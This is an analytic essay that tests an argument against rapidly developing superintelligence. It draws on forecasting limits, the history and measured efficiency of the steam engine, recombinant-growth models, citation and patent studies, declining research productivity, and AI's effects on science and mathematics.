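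Weather forecasts become random after about fifteen days, according to the Hindustan Times. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, runs a competition for AI weather forecasts made several weeks ahead. The competition's first results suggest that, even with machine learning, it is still difficult to beat the historical average for the time of year when forecasting three to four weeks ahead.

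Chaos therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. In the example, every doubling of the data adds a day, just as every doubling of practice adds 10 points for the uncapped learner. But the amount of data needed grows so fast that in practice there may as well be a fixed limit, and intelligence does little to make up for missing measurements.

Politics may have a similar sensitivity. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in which the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody could have forecast how. Yet skill has allowed people to forecast politics much further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that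 superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so chaos evidently didn't set most people's limit. Nobody knows whether the best forecasters are close to a limit, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also describes the ceiling for social systems as unknown.

An agent can achieve a goal even when it can't forecast far ahead. A driver can't predict the traffic an hour from now, but can still reach the destination by watching the road and correcting course.

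### Speed, copies and volume of data

Smith takes Chollet's claim seriously and had suggested something similar a year earlier. He thinks people may be close to the best possible at finding patterns in sparse data and exercising judgment. But he replies that AI could still bring very large gains by combining roughly human intelligence with the abilities of a computer.

The simplest of these is copying. Nobody knows how to raise the number of people quickly, but a company can build another data centre and run more AI agents. AI can also take in far more detail than a person. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines depend on thousands of small tricks spread among its employees, many of whom don't know exactly what they are doing right. AI with enough sensors in a factory might identify such tricks and suggest improvements much faster. Many of the suggestions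 would fail when the factory tried them, but the successful ones would allow another round of improvements.

Smith speculates that parts of nature or society follow "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for AI to use. He points to language, which AI models now produce fluently although researchers never found simple rules for it. Chollet thinks groups of people with ordinary computers could come close to AI's scientific ability. Smith answers that people have to simplify a pattern before they can explain it to each other, while a computer can use the whole pattern.

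Forecasting already provides some evidence for the advantages of speed and volume. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Reading more sources can also lower the floor on the Brier score, as learning about the secret deal did, so speed may improve accuracy even when judgment stays the same.

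Adding more forecasters doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. In Wilson's summer results, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Copying still gives an economy more workers, which is useful even if none has better judgment than the first. Smith expects the result to be more like another industrial revolution than infinite output.

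## The steam engine: a macro-invention and the improvements that followed

The steam engine powered much of the first industrial revolution. Its history is a test of two of the argument's premises: that knowledge within a domain levels off, and that the largest advances come from connecting domains. Several of the engine's parts came from other fields. Measurements of its efficiency cover an unusually long period because mine owners wanted to know how much coal their pumps burned.

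### What Mokyr meant by a macro-invention

The economic historian Joel Mokyr introduced the terms macro-invention and micro-invention in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) quotes both definitions. Micro-inventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". In a macro-invention, "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent, emerges more or less ab nihilo" (out of nothing). A macro-invention usually works badly until micro-inventions improve it, and micro-inventions need an existing technique to work on.

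Mokyr defines a macro-invention as a radical idea without a clear precedent, whether or not it connects domains. The argument against superintelligence adds the claims that such ideas come from joining fields and that no single mind could do all the joining. Mokyr originally attributed macro-inventions largely to luck. In a later survey of economic growth, he wrote of the "flashing insight" behind water mills and the printing press, which sounds more like the work of one person than of a network.

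The first of these added claims fits Mokyr's definition awkwardly, since an invention made from parts of other fields has precedents in those fields. The claim and the definition are compatible if the parts are old and only the combination is new. Mokyr has also accepted that some macro-inventions took several steps.

### Where the parts came from

The steam engine's oldest ingredient was the physics of air pressure. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli showed that the weight of the atmosphere can hold up a column of mercury. Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, later pumped the air out from under a piston, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down hard enough to lift heavy weights. Christiaan Huygens then hired the French physicist Denis Papin to explore making a vacuum by exploding gunpowder. According to Matt Ridley's *How Innovation Works*, Papin realized that condensing steam might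 work better, and between 1690 and 1695 he built a small cylinder whose piston lifted a weight as the steam cooled. Because Papin had worked for Huygens, the link between the physics of air pressure and his steam cylinder is well documented.

Mines flooded as they got deeper, which created a need for pumps. In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump without a piston, but according to the historian Eugene Ferguson, it never succeeded in mines. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, succeeded in 1712 after about a decade of trials. According to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity, his first engine had a cylinder almost two feet wide and eight feet high. It raised about 130 gallons of water a minute from a depth of 150 feet.

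Steam filled the cylinder below the piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down, which tipped a large beam and pulled up the pump rod at the other end. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) describes this as von Guericke's experiment repeated, with the mine's water as the weight.

That describes the machine accurately, but Newcomen left no account of how he thought of it. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844) quotes the Scottish physicist John Robison, who wrote that Newcomen and his partner, a glazier, had "dabbled much" with Savery's engine. Robison also reported that the scientist Robert Hooke had made notes for Newcomen on Papin's work, but later historians could not find them. How the physics reached Newcomen is therefore mostly guesswork, though his craft skill is certain.

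James Watt was an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow. Samuel Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, dates Watt's interest in the steam engine to 1759, when Robison brought it to his attention. Newcomen's engine was by then common enough for universities to teach with models of it, and Watt studied one. The engine's cylinder had to cool at every stroke, so much of the steam for the next stroke went into reheating the metal. Cooling the cylinder less would save steam but weaken the vacuum, because the warm water left inside would boil as the pressure dropped. Watt solved this by letting the steam rush into a separate condenser, a second vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

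How much Watt's condenser owed to the chemist Joseph Black is disputed. Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that steam gives off as it turns into water at the same temperature. A pound of steam gives off enough to bring more than five pounds of ice-cold water to the boil. Black believed this discovery had given Watt the idea for the condenser, and Robison called Watt a pupil of Black's.

Watt rejected both claims in a letter of 1814, later printed as *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*. He had never attended Black's lectures. He had measured how much cold water the engine needed to condense its steam, and when he couldn't understand why so little steam heated so much water, he asked Black. Watt wrote that Black's theory helped him calculate quantities, but the condenser came from two older facts, that steam condenses on cold bodies and that water in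 a vacuum boils below 100°F.

Watt was writing almost fifty years after the invention and had a reputation to protect. But he could also quote Black's testimony, from a patent case in 1796–97, that Watt was the sole inventor. The magazine Distillations gives another order of events, in which Watt told Black about the improved engine and both men then saw that it supported the theory. The connection between fields holds whichever account is right, because Watt credited the fact about boiling in a vacuum partly to William Cullen, another academic chemist. The engine also influenced science. According to *James Watt, Chemist* (2014), Watt's experiments on steam led him to a chemistry of heat that went beyond Black's.

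Watt still needed an accurately bored cylinder. Newcomen had sealed his piston with a layer of water, but water would have cooled Watt's cylinder, so the piston had to fit closely without it. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster, patented a more accurate way of boring cannon in 1774 and was boring cylinders for Watt a year later. The link between cannon boring and the steam engine is well documented, since Wilkinson's workshop did both jobs. He had to adapt the method for Watt. Because a cylinder is open at both ends, he could support the cutting bar at both ends, which is impossible in a cannon.

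### How much water a bushel of coal could raise

Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives the duties below, except the first, which is an estimate based on his remark that Smeaton almost doubled earlier results. The last column assumes that a bushel of good coal contains about 900 million foot-pounds of energy.

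| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomen engines before Smeaton | about 5 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1% |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 2% |
| Watt's engine, fully developed | 26 | 3% |
| Average Cornish engine, 1821 | 28 | 3% |
| Average Cornish engine, about 1844 | over 50 | 6% |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1844 | over 100 | 11% |

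(Cornish engineers usually counted 94 pounds of coal to the bushel, which would lower the last three percentages by about a tenth.)

John Smeaton improved Newcomen's engine by building a small model of it and varying one component at a time. This systematic micro-invention brought the design to a duty of 7–10 million, sixty years after the first engine. Watt's condenser then almost doubled the duty again. The sequence is a clear example of how improvement can level off under one technique and resume with a new one.

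Watt's own engine reached a plateau for different reasons. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged Cornish mines a third of what the new engine saved on fuel. Suppose a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9.45 million would have burned 1,000 bushels of coal a month. A Watt engine with a duty of 26 million would do the same work with about 363. Of the 637 bushels saved, the mine would pay Boulton and Watt the price of 212 and keep the rest. The partners also enforced their patent strictly, which prevented Jonathan Hornblower from perfecting the two-cylinder engine he had developed in 1781.

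The patent expired in 1800, but efficiency didn't improve straight away. Mine owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, Lean's Engine Reporter, to publish each engine's design and duty. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure version of Watt's engine and let anyone copy it. Engineers improved it by raising the pressure further and closing the steam valve earlier in each stroke, so that the trapped steam did more of the work by expanding. They also enlarged the boilers and stopped heat from leaking. Average duty nearly doubled in about twenty years. Pole found it hard to say who had made each improvement, or when and how.

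The magazine Farm Collector dates the Cornish engine's peak to the 1840s and says ordinary piston engines took years to match it. Average duty slowly fell after the 1850s, when Cornish copper mining went into recession, so economic conditions also shaped this plateau.

The best duty grew by about 2.3% a year, from about 5 million in 1712 to 100 million in 1844. There was feedback of the kind Good had in mind, since steam engines drained coal mines and blew air into the furnaces that made iron for more engines. But this feedback was far too weak to produce anything like an explosion in efficiency.

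### The limit on any heat engine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of every heat engine has an upper limit. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. In modern terms, the largest share it can turn into work is

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). If steam enters at 100°C and condenses at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. The table uses rounded, typical temperatures. Its last column also includes losses such as friction and heat that escapes up the chimney.

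| Engine | Hot side | Cold side | Carnot limit | Best efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watt's engine | 100°C | 40°C | 16% | 3% |
| Cornish engine | 140°C | 40°C | 24% | 11% |
| Modern steam turbine | 600°C | 30°C | 65% | over 45% |
| Gas turbine whose exhaust heat drives a steam turbine | 1,500°C | 30°C | 83% | over 60% |

The steam turbine, which Charles Parsons introduced in 1884, replaced the piston with rows of spinning blades. It can use steam that has expanded almost to a vacuum, which would need an impractically large cylinder in a piston engine. Better steel later allowed much hotter steam. But heat in a steam engine has to pass through the walls of the boiler, so the steam can't be hotter than the metal can withstand. Internal combustion avoids this limit by burning the fuel inside the engine. The gas in a diesel engine can briefly exceed 2,000°C while cooling keeps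 the walls at a few hundred degrees. The largest diesel engines turn about half of their fuel's energy into work.

These changes raised the efficiency limit set by Carnot's formula, by improving the temperatures at which engines ran, and brought engines closer to that limit. Carnot's formula still applies to all of these engines, but not to a fuel cell, which produces electricity from fuel without first turning the energy into heat. A fuel cell still can't produce more energy than it takes in.

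So the ceiling depends on how broadly one defines the domain. Newcomen's design levelled off at about 1% efficiency, and the Cornish engine at about 11%. Heat engines as a whole have passed 60%, and nothing that gets its energy from fuel can go far beyond 100%. The second premise is true of each technique, but it tells us little about how much people can improve by changing techniques. Watt's contemporaries had room for a thirtyfold improvement, while today's engineers have room for less than a twofold one. The engineers of 1800 could not have known this, because Carnot did not publish his result until 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's first engine.

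### A leap or a chain of small steps

Some historians doubt that the steam engine was a leap. Forrester quotes several in *The Invention of the Steam Engine*. H. W. Dickinson thought Newcomen's engine was "little more than a combination of known parts" with one or two ideas added. Aubrey Burstall believed that somebody else would soon have built one if Newcomen hadn't, and that Papin had failed only because he was not a practical mechanic. L. T. C. Rolt, however, was amazed that one man had made such a "staggering advance".

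The historian Anton Howes goes back further in *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*. In the 1620s Giovanni Branca drew a mill for hot metal bars, to be powered by the smoke from a blacksmith's forge. Howes concludes that people had been trying for centuries to get mechanical work from heat.

Dickinson's description is a problem for Mokyr's idea of invention out of nothing, but it fits the argument against superintelligence, since the third premise would predict a new combination of known parts. The efficiency figures give more support to those who emphasize small steps. Duty rose about twentyfold between Newcomen's early engines and the best Cornish ones. Watt's condenser immediately raised it by a factor of 1.9, which leaves a factor of about ten for everything else. This comparison is a little unfair to Watt, because the Cornish engines kept his condenser and might have achieved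 much less without it. It also can't measure Newcomen's contribution, because there was no earlier working mine engine to compare his with.

The economic historian Robert Allen uses prices to explain the great inventions of the period. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that replaced workers with coal and equipment was worth years of expensive experiments. The steam engine fits this explanation well. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it mainly suited coal mines, where fuel cost very little. Watt found his first important market in Cornwall, where coal was expensive because it had to come by sea from Wales. If Allen is right, prices explain why it was worth connecting physics with mining at that time and place, but not how anyone saw the connection.

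Nuvolari and colleagues tested both accounts on all 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850. They ranked the patents by combining references in the technical and legal literature of the period, mentions in ten modern reference books, and the inventor's presence in biographical sources. Watt's condenser ranked first. The top patents appeared at irregular intervals, which fits Mokyr's emphasis on luck, while lesser ones tended to follow breakthroughs and track the business cycle. The top patents also seemed more likely to save labour, which supports Allen's account.

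Allen also proposed that the great inventors were usually outsiders to the trade they changed. This would have supported the third premise, since outsiders bring knowledge from elsewhere, but Nuvolari and colleagues found that most were professional engineers. Their finding may not weaken the premise much, because engineers of the period often worked in many trades. Smeaton, for example, also built a lighthouse, harbours and mills.

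The ranking leaves out two of the most important steps in the history of steam. Savery's 1698 patent, granted two years before the data begin, covered Newcomen's engine, and Trevithick never patented his Cornish engine of 1812. Cornish engineers generally preferred publishing to patenting, and they took out only 14 of the 873 steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852.

A more basic problem with using the steam engine as evidence is that historians have studied its ancestry closely because it succeeded, and a search that thorough would probably find borrowed parts in almost any machine. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts warned that much of the writing on why Britain industrialized first may mistake what came before for what caused it. Failed inventions also combined ideas from different fields. In 1736 Jonathan Hulls patented a steam-powered tugboat that nobody is known to have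 tested, and William Congreve later designed an engine that was supposed to run forever on water rising through narrow spaces. Hindsight also affects the ranking, since two of its three measures come mainly from modern books. Wilkinson's boring machine scores highly in those books, but writers of the time rarely mentioned it.

A fair test of the third premise would have to count connections among failures as well as successes, which is possible with large collections of papers and patents.

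### Who did the connecting

Individuals made most of the connections in this story. Papin knew the vacuum experiments and tried to build engines, Watt combined instrument making with measurements of heat, and Wilkinson bored both cannon and cylinders. Having the idea was often the easier part. Watt thought of the condenser in 1765 but waited ten years for a good enough cylinder. John Barber patented a gas turbine in 1791, long before anyone could build a useful one. In *Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2012), Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr emphasize the skilled workmen who could build, adapt and repair what a few inventors had designed.

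News of other people's work spread unreliably. In January 1705 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz sent Papin a printed drawing of Savery's engine and asked for his opinion. Papin had experimented with his own steam pump seven years earlier, but both men seem to have missed a description of Savery's pump that had been in print since at least 1702. Savery himself may have taken the idea from a book by the Marquess of Worcester, according to the American Physical Society's history article *July 2, 1698* (2018). When Savery offered the Navy a boat driven by paddlewheels, an official dismissed him as one of the "interloping people" who invent things for trades they don't belong to.

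A single agent that had read everything in print could have avoided many of these delays. It would still have needed something like Newcomen's decade of trials, because no theory of the time could predict how well an engine would work.

Cornwall is the best evidence that many learners did something a single learner could not. Dozens of mines ran different engines side by side and published the results. A few engineers kept trying two-cylinder designs after most had settled on one cylinder, and Nuvolari thinks this probably kept the district from getting stuck with a design that was better only than similar ones. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the district, and engineers built their reputations on good published results.

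Boulton and Watt could have made similar comparisons. They put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801 and had to estimate how much fuel each one saved to charge for the savings. But they earned their royalties from the existing design and had little reason to help anyone replace it. The slow progress of those years therefore probably had more to do with who profited from improvement than with limits on what one firm could learn.

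## Papers and patents: how often new work combines distant fields

Papers and patents allow a fairer test of the third premise than famous inventions do, because nearly all of them are obscure. Researchers can estimate how far apart the ideas in each paper or patent were, then check whether the unusual combinations did better than the rest. Economists have also modelled how combining ideas could make growth accelerate and what would limit it.

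### Ideas that join in pairs

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared research to plant breeding. Researchers cross two existing ideas, pay to develop the result, and occasionally get something useful, which they can then cross with any other idea. Once Edison had a working light bulb, for instance, other inventors could make it part of a headlight or a desk lamp.

A stock of n ideas forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 ideas, assuming that 1% of pairs are useful and that researchers test every new pair in each round. The table works through this example, rounding down.

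| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The stock grows by about half in each of the first three rounds, but more than ninefold in the sixth. This is the kind of compounding Good described, and it doesn't require anyone to become more intelligent. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* draws a similar conclusion from the economist Brian Arthur's account of technology, in which inventions would multiply faster than exponentially.

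The explosion stops when researchers can no longer afford to test all the pairs. If each test costs $1 million, US economic output in 2020 (about $21 trillion) would pay for 21 million tests. Round six would take less than a tenth of that year's output, but round seven would take more than seven times as much as the whole. From then on, having more pairs doesn't speed up growth, which depends on how fast the money for testing grows. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

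This would explain why income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for a century instead of accelerating. But the steady rate also depends on the useful share staying at 1%. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas get harder to combine, and it can accelerate without limit if they get easier to combine.

### Ten specialists and one generalist

Suppose a science consists of 1,000 ideas, which form 499,500 pairs. Ten specialists each know 100 of the ideas, with no overlap. Each specialist knows both ideas in 4,950 pairs, so together they cover 49,500, or about 10%. Each of the other 450,000 pairs joins ideas known to two different specialists. If every two specialists met once, their 45 meetings could cover all of these pairs, but they would have 10,000 pairs to discuss at each meeting.

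An agent that knew all 1,000 ideas could see every pair without any meetings, so the third premise on its own seems to favour Good.

A defender of the argument can reply that testing a pair takes far more work than seeing it. Suppose the agent can run 1,000 tests a year, the specialists together can run the same number, and 1% of pairs are useful whether or not they cross fields. Both will find about ten useful ideas a year, and the specialists won't run out of untested pairs for 49 years. Until then, the agent gains nothing from the 450,000 pairs that only it can see unless pairs that cross fields are better than average or it can tell in advance which pairs are worth testing. If it chose well enough for 5% of its tests to succeed, it would find fifty useful ideas a year.

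Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI that makes this kind of prediction and find that it could speed up discovery. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that they doubt the effect can last forever, because the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any machine. 266 ideas can form 2²⁶⁶ combinations, or about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of combinations seems a weak reason to expect AI to stall, since nobody has to examine them all to find good ones. AlphaGo Zero examined a tiny fraction of the possible games of Go, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered his mind.

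Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, lets combinations vary in quality instead of dividing them into useful and useless. If quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, finding a combination better than 0 takes two tries on average, beating 1 takes about six, and beating 5 takes more than 3 million. The best of the specialists' 49,500 pairs would then score about 4.1, and the best of all 499,500 would score about 4.6, so seeing ten times as many pairs improves the best one by only about an eighth. The generalist would gain much more if extreme values were more common.

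Combinations of more than two ideas change the result. A stock of n ideas can form 2ⁿ combinations, and if their quality follows a bell curve, the best one scores roughly √(1.4n) standard deviations above average. Quadrupling the number of ideas therefore doubles the best score, so exponential growth in ideas produces exponential growth in quality. But Charles Jones assumes that sorting through all the combinations takes no resources and that only developing the promising ones does. If examining each combination also took resources, progress would slow down.

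### Unusual references in 17.9 million papers

These models leave open whether combinations that cross fields are better than average. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues investigated this in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), using a four-step analysis of the reference lists of 17.9 million papers from every field of science.

1. List every pair of works that a paper cites, and note which two journals the works appeared in.
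2. Count how often each pair of journals occurs across all papers published that year.
3. Shuffle the citations at random many times, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, to find out how often the pair would occur by chance.
4. Subtract the chance figure from the real one and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled results. This is the pair's z score.

If two journals occur together 120 times and the shuffled versions average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the z score is 2. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a very common pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a rare one.

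Each paper has a list of z scores. Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as conventional overall if its median score was in the upper half of all papers. They counted it as also containing some unusual pairs if its 10th percentile score was below zero. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table gives the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits.

| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
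| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Unusual pairs raised the hit rate by about 3.3 percentage points in both rows, and the pattern was similar across fields and decades. This is probably the best evidence that combining distant knowledge helps. But the papers that did best combined mostly very conventional pairs with a few unusual ones. Citations peaked for papers more conventional than about 85–95% of the rest, so going deeply into one field seems to matter at least as much as connecting it to another.

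Only 6.7% of papers had the best combination. Since 9.11% of those became hits, they produced about 12% of all hits (0.067 × 9.11/5). The third premise is that the largest advances come from connecting domains, but most of the highly cited papers lacked this combination.

Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of papers with one author, though the two groups were about equally conventional overall. This partly supports the fourth premise, since a larger group knows more fields, but more than a third of single-author papers also contained such pairs.

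All these figures measure connections indirectly. Citations reflect popularity as well as importance, and a pair of journals only roughly represents a pair of fields. In the 1990s, only 40% of journal pairs from different disciplines had a z score below zero, because some disciplines have been connected for a long time. Reference lists may also omit the source of an idea. Uzzi and colleagues note that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in familiar geometry and left out the calculus that had helped him find them. The figures also exclude unpublished failed projects.

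### Two centuries of patent codes

The US patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new, so this record doesn't depend on what the inventor chose to cite. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 broad classes. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvins. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) counted these codes on patents from 1790 to 2010.

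In the nineteenth century, nearly half of all patents had a single code, but the share has fallen to about 12%. Throughout the period, about 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing one. New codes became much rarer after about 1870. About 150,000 had appeared by the late nineteenth century, and later inventors mostly combined what those codes described.

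The steady 60% does not show that new combinations are more valuable than old ones, and Youn and colleagues say their work does not address quality. The figure may also overstate how adventurous inventors are. A patent with ten codes will almost always have a combination that nobody has used before, even if all ten describe closely related things, and the average number of codes per patent has been rising.

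Youn and colleagues called a patent's combination of technology codes narrow if all the codes came from one class, and broad otherwise. Among patents with several codes, about half were narrow before 1930. The share fell to about 30% after the Second World War and later rose back to about half. Since around 1970, then, inventors have become less likely to connect distant technologies, even though they have far more to choose from. Youn and colleagues suggest that truly novel combinations may be hard to keep finding, or that incentives have shifted towards specialization.

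The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique behind much of biotechnology, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class. It closely resembles the papers that did best in Uzzi's data, which added a few distant elements to many closely related ones.

Patents in these records have grown roughly exponentially, with no sign of the explosive growth in the early rounds of Weitzman's model. The model predicts exponential growth once people have more pairs of ideas than they can test. However, the patent office opened only in 1790, so its records could be missing an earlier explosive stage.

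### The burden of knowledge

Specialization may also have increased because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier of a field. Benjamin Jones, one of Uzzi's co-authors, called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. People can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower field and relying on colleagues for the rest.

Benjamin Jones found signs of both responses in the records of US inventors. The average age at a first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The likelihood that an inventor would change fields between patents fell by about 6% per decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from about 1.7 in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 in the late 1990s. In separate work on Nobel prizewinners and great inventors, he found that the average age at their major achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Starting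 six years later would shorten a career that otherwise ran from 30 to 65 by about a sixth.

If the ten specialists' science grows to 2,000 ideas and each person can still learn only 100, it will need twenty specialists. Together they will see 99,000 of the 1,999,000 pairs of ideas that might be connected, so the share they see falls from about 10% to 5%. By 2013, the database that Uzzi and colleagues used was adding more than 1.4 million articles a year. Someone who read one an hour, day and night, would need about 160 years to finish one year's articles.

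The burden of knowledge means that connecting fields now takes many people, but only because people learn slowly. In a single training run, a language model can take in far more of the literature than a person can. It still has to identify which two ideas belong together. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do this even with both stories in memory.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

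In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much progress researchers get for their effort by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

Computer chips were their most striking case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up that rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by nearly 7% a year. They found that research productivity also fell for crop yields and medicine, and according to Not Boring's *what do you do with an idea*, it fell in every case they examined.

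The chip figures are strong evidence of diminishing returns, but they show no sign of a ceiling. Transistor counts grew as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, though this took 18 times as many researchers. As with Elo ratings in Go and chess, whether returns diminish depends on the unit. The twenty-first doubling added about a million times (2²⁰) as many transistors as the first, so each researcher became far more productive when output is counted in transistors. Bloom and colleagues used percentage growth because that is how economists measure living standards.

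Falling productivity in one technology might not matter if researchers could move to a new one, as engine builders did when they turned from pistons to turbines. Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* describes technological progress as the sum of many S-curves, each rising and then flattening in its own sector. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Crawford also expects some areas to slow while people keep discovering new ones.

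For growth to stay steady in this way, the supply of new domains would have to keep growing. Suppose one new domain opens every decade, and each eventually adds 100 units of output and then stops growing. An economy of 1,000 units grows by 10% in a decade, but by the time it reaches 2,000 units it grows by only 5%. To keep growing at 10%, it needs two new domains per decade or one twice as large.

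Economy-wide figures suggest that new domains have made up for only part of the decline in older ones. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the number of US researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. If new fields had fully replaced exhausted ones, so many more researchers should have produced much faster growth. The scarcity of new patent codes since 1870 and the return of narrow combinations since 1970 also suggest this.

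This evidence is inconclusive because growth statistics are poor at measuring the value of entirely new products, and counting codes gives the first superconducting device the same weight as a minor part. Youn's figures also suggest that a nearly fixed set of components can support more than a century of invention, so progress may not need many new domains.

### AI and the breadth of research

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that scientists who use AI work on a narrower range of topics, although AI might be expected to broaden their work if it makes many fields easier to search. They studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, and experts checked a sample of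 its decisions. James Evans, one of the group, also co-wrote the paper rejecting the idea of one titanic mind improving itself.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then compared random batches of equal size and found that the AI papers covered 4.63% less of the space than the other papers.

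A typical AI paper and the papers citing it covered slightly more ground than their counterparts without AI, so the cause was not that AI papers inspired narrower work. But the citing papers cited one another 22% less often, as if each researcher had responded to the same famous result without noticing the others. Some nearly duplicated each other. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's original popularity and funding made almost no difference. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, may therefore get less attention.

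The study compares AI papers, which were only 0.75% of the total, with other papers, so it can't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, since ambitious scientists may be more likely both to adopt AI and to choose popular topics. Most of the AI in the study consisted of older methods for finding patterns in data. A tool that needs a large dataset will draw people to fields that have one, but we can infer little from this about a system that has read the literature of every field and can look for connections itself.

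AI papers also had 1.33 fewer authors on average, mostly because they included fewer junior scientists. AI could be doing some of the work that had required colleagues because of the burden of knowledge. Smaller teams could also reduce novelty, if the teams in Uzzi's data found unusual combinations because their members knew different things.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes AI's overall effect on creativity as theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make searches close to existing knowledge more efficient while discouraging searches further away. Early evidence gives some reason to expect that language models will have a different effect from the older tools. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, studied papers from three large preprint collections and found that scientists who used language models produced more manuscripts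 and cited more varied work. The pair count would lead us to expect this kind of change from a machine that has read more than any specialist, although citing more varied work is not the same as making a discovery that connects two fields.

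## Mathematics by AI in 2026: whether one system connects separate fields

Language models are trained on work from every branch of mathematics, so they can try far more pairs of ideas than any specialist can. In 2026 they solved several famous open problems. The solutions are public, so mathematicians have been able to study where the ideas came from and whether the models applied ideas from one field to another.

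A system can solve an open problem in three ways. It may find a published result that people interested in the problem had missed, apply a known tool in a new place, or create a new concept, as the inventors of calculus did. The argument's third premise, that the largest advances come from connecting domains, is mainly about the second way, when the tool and the problem belong to different fields.

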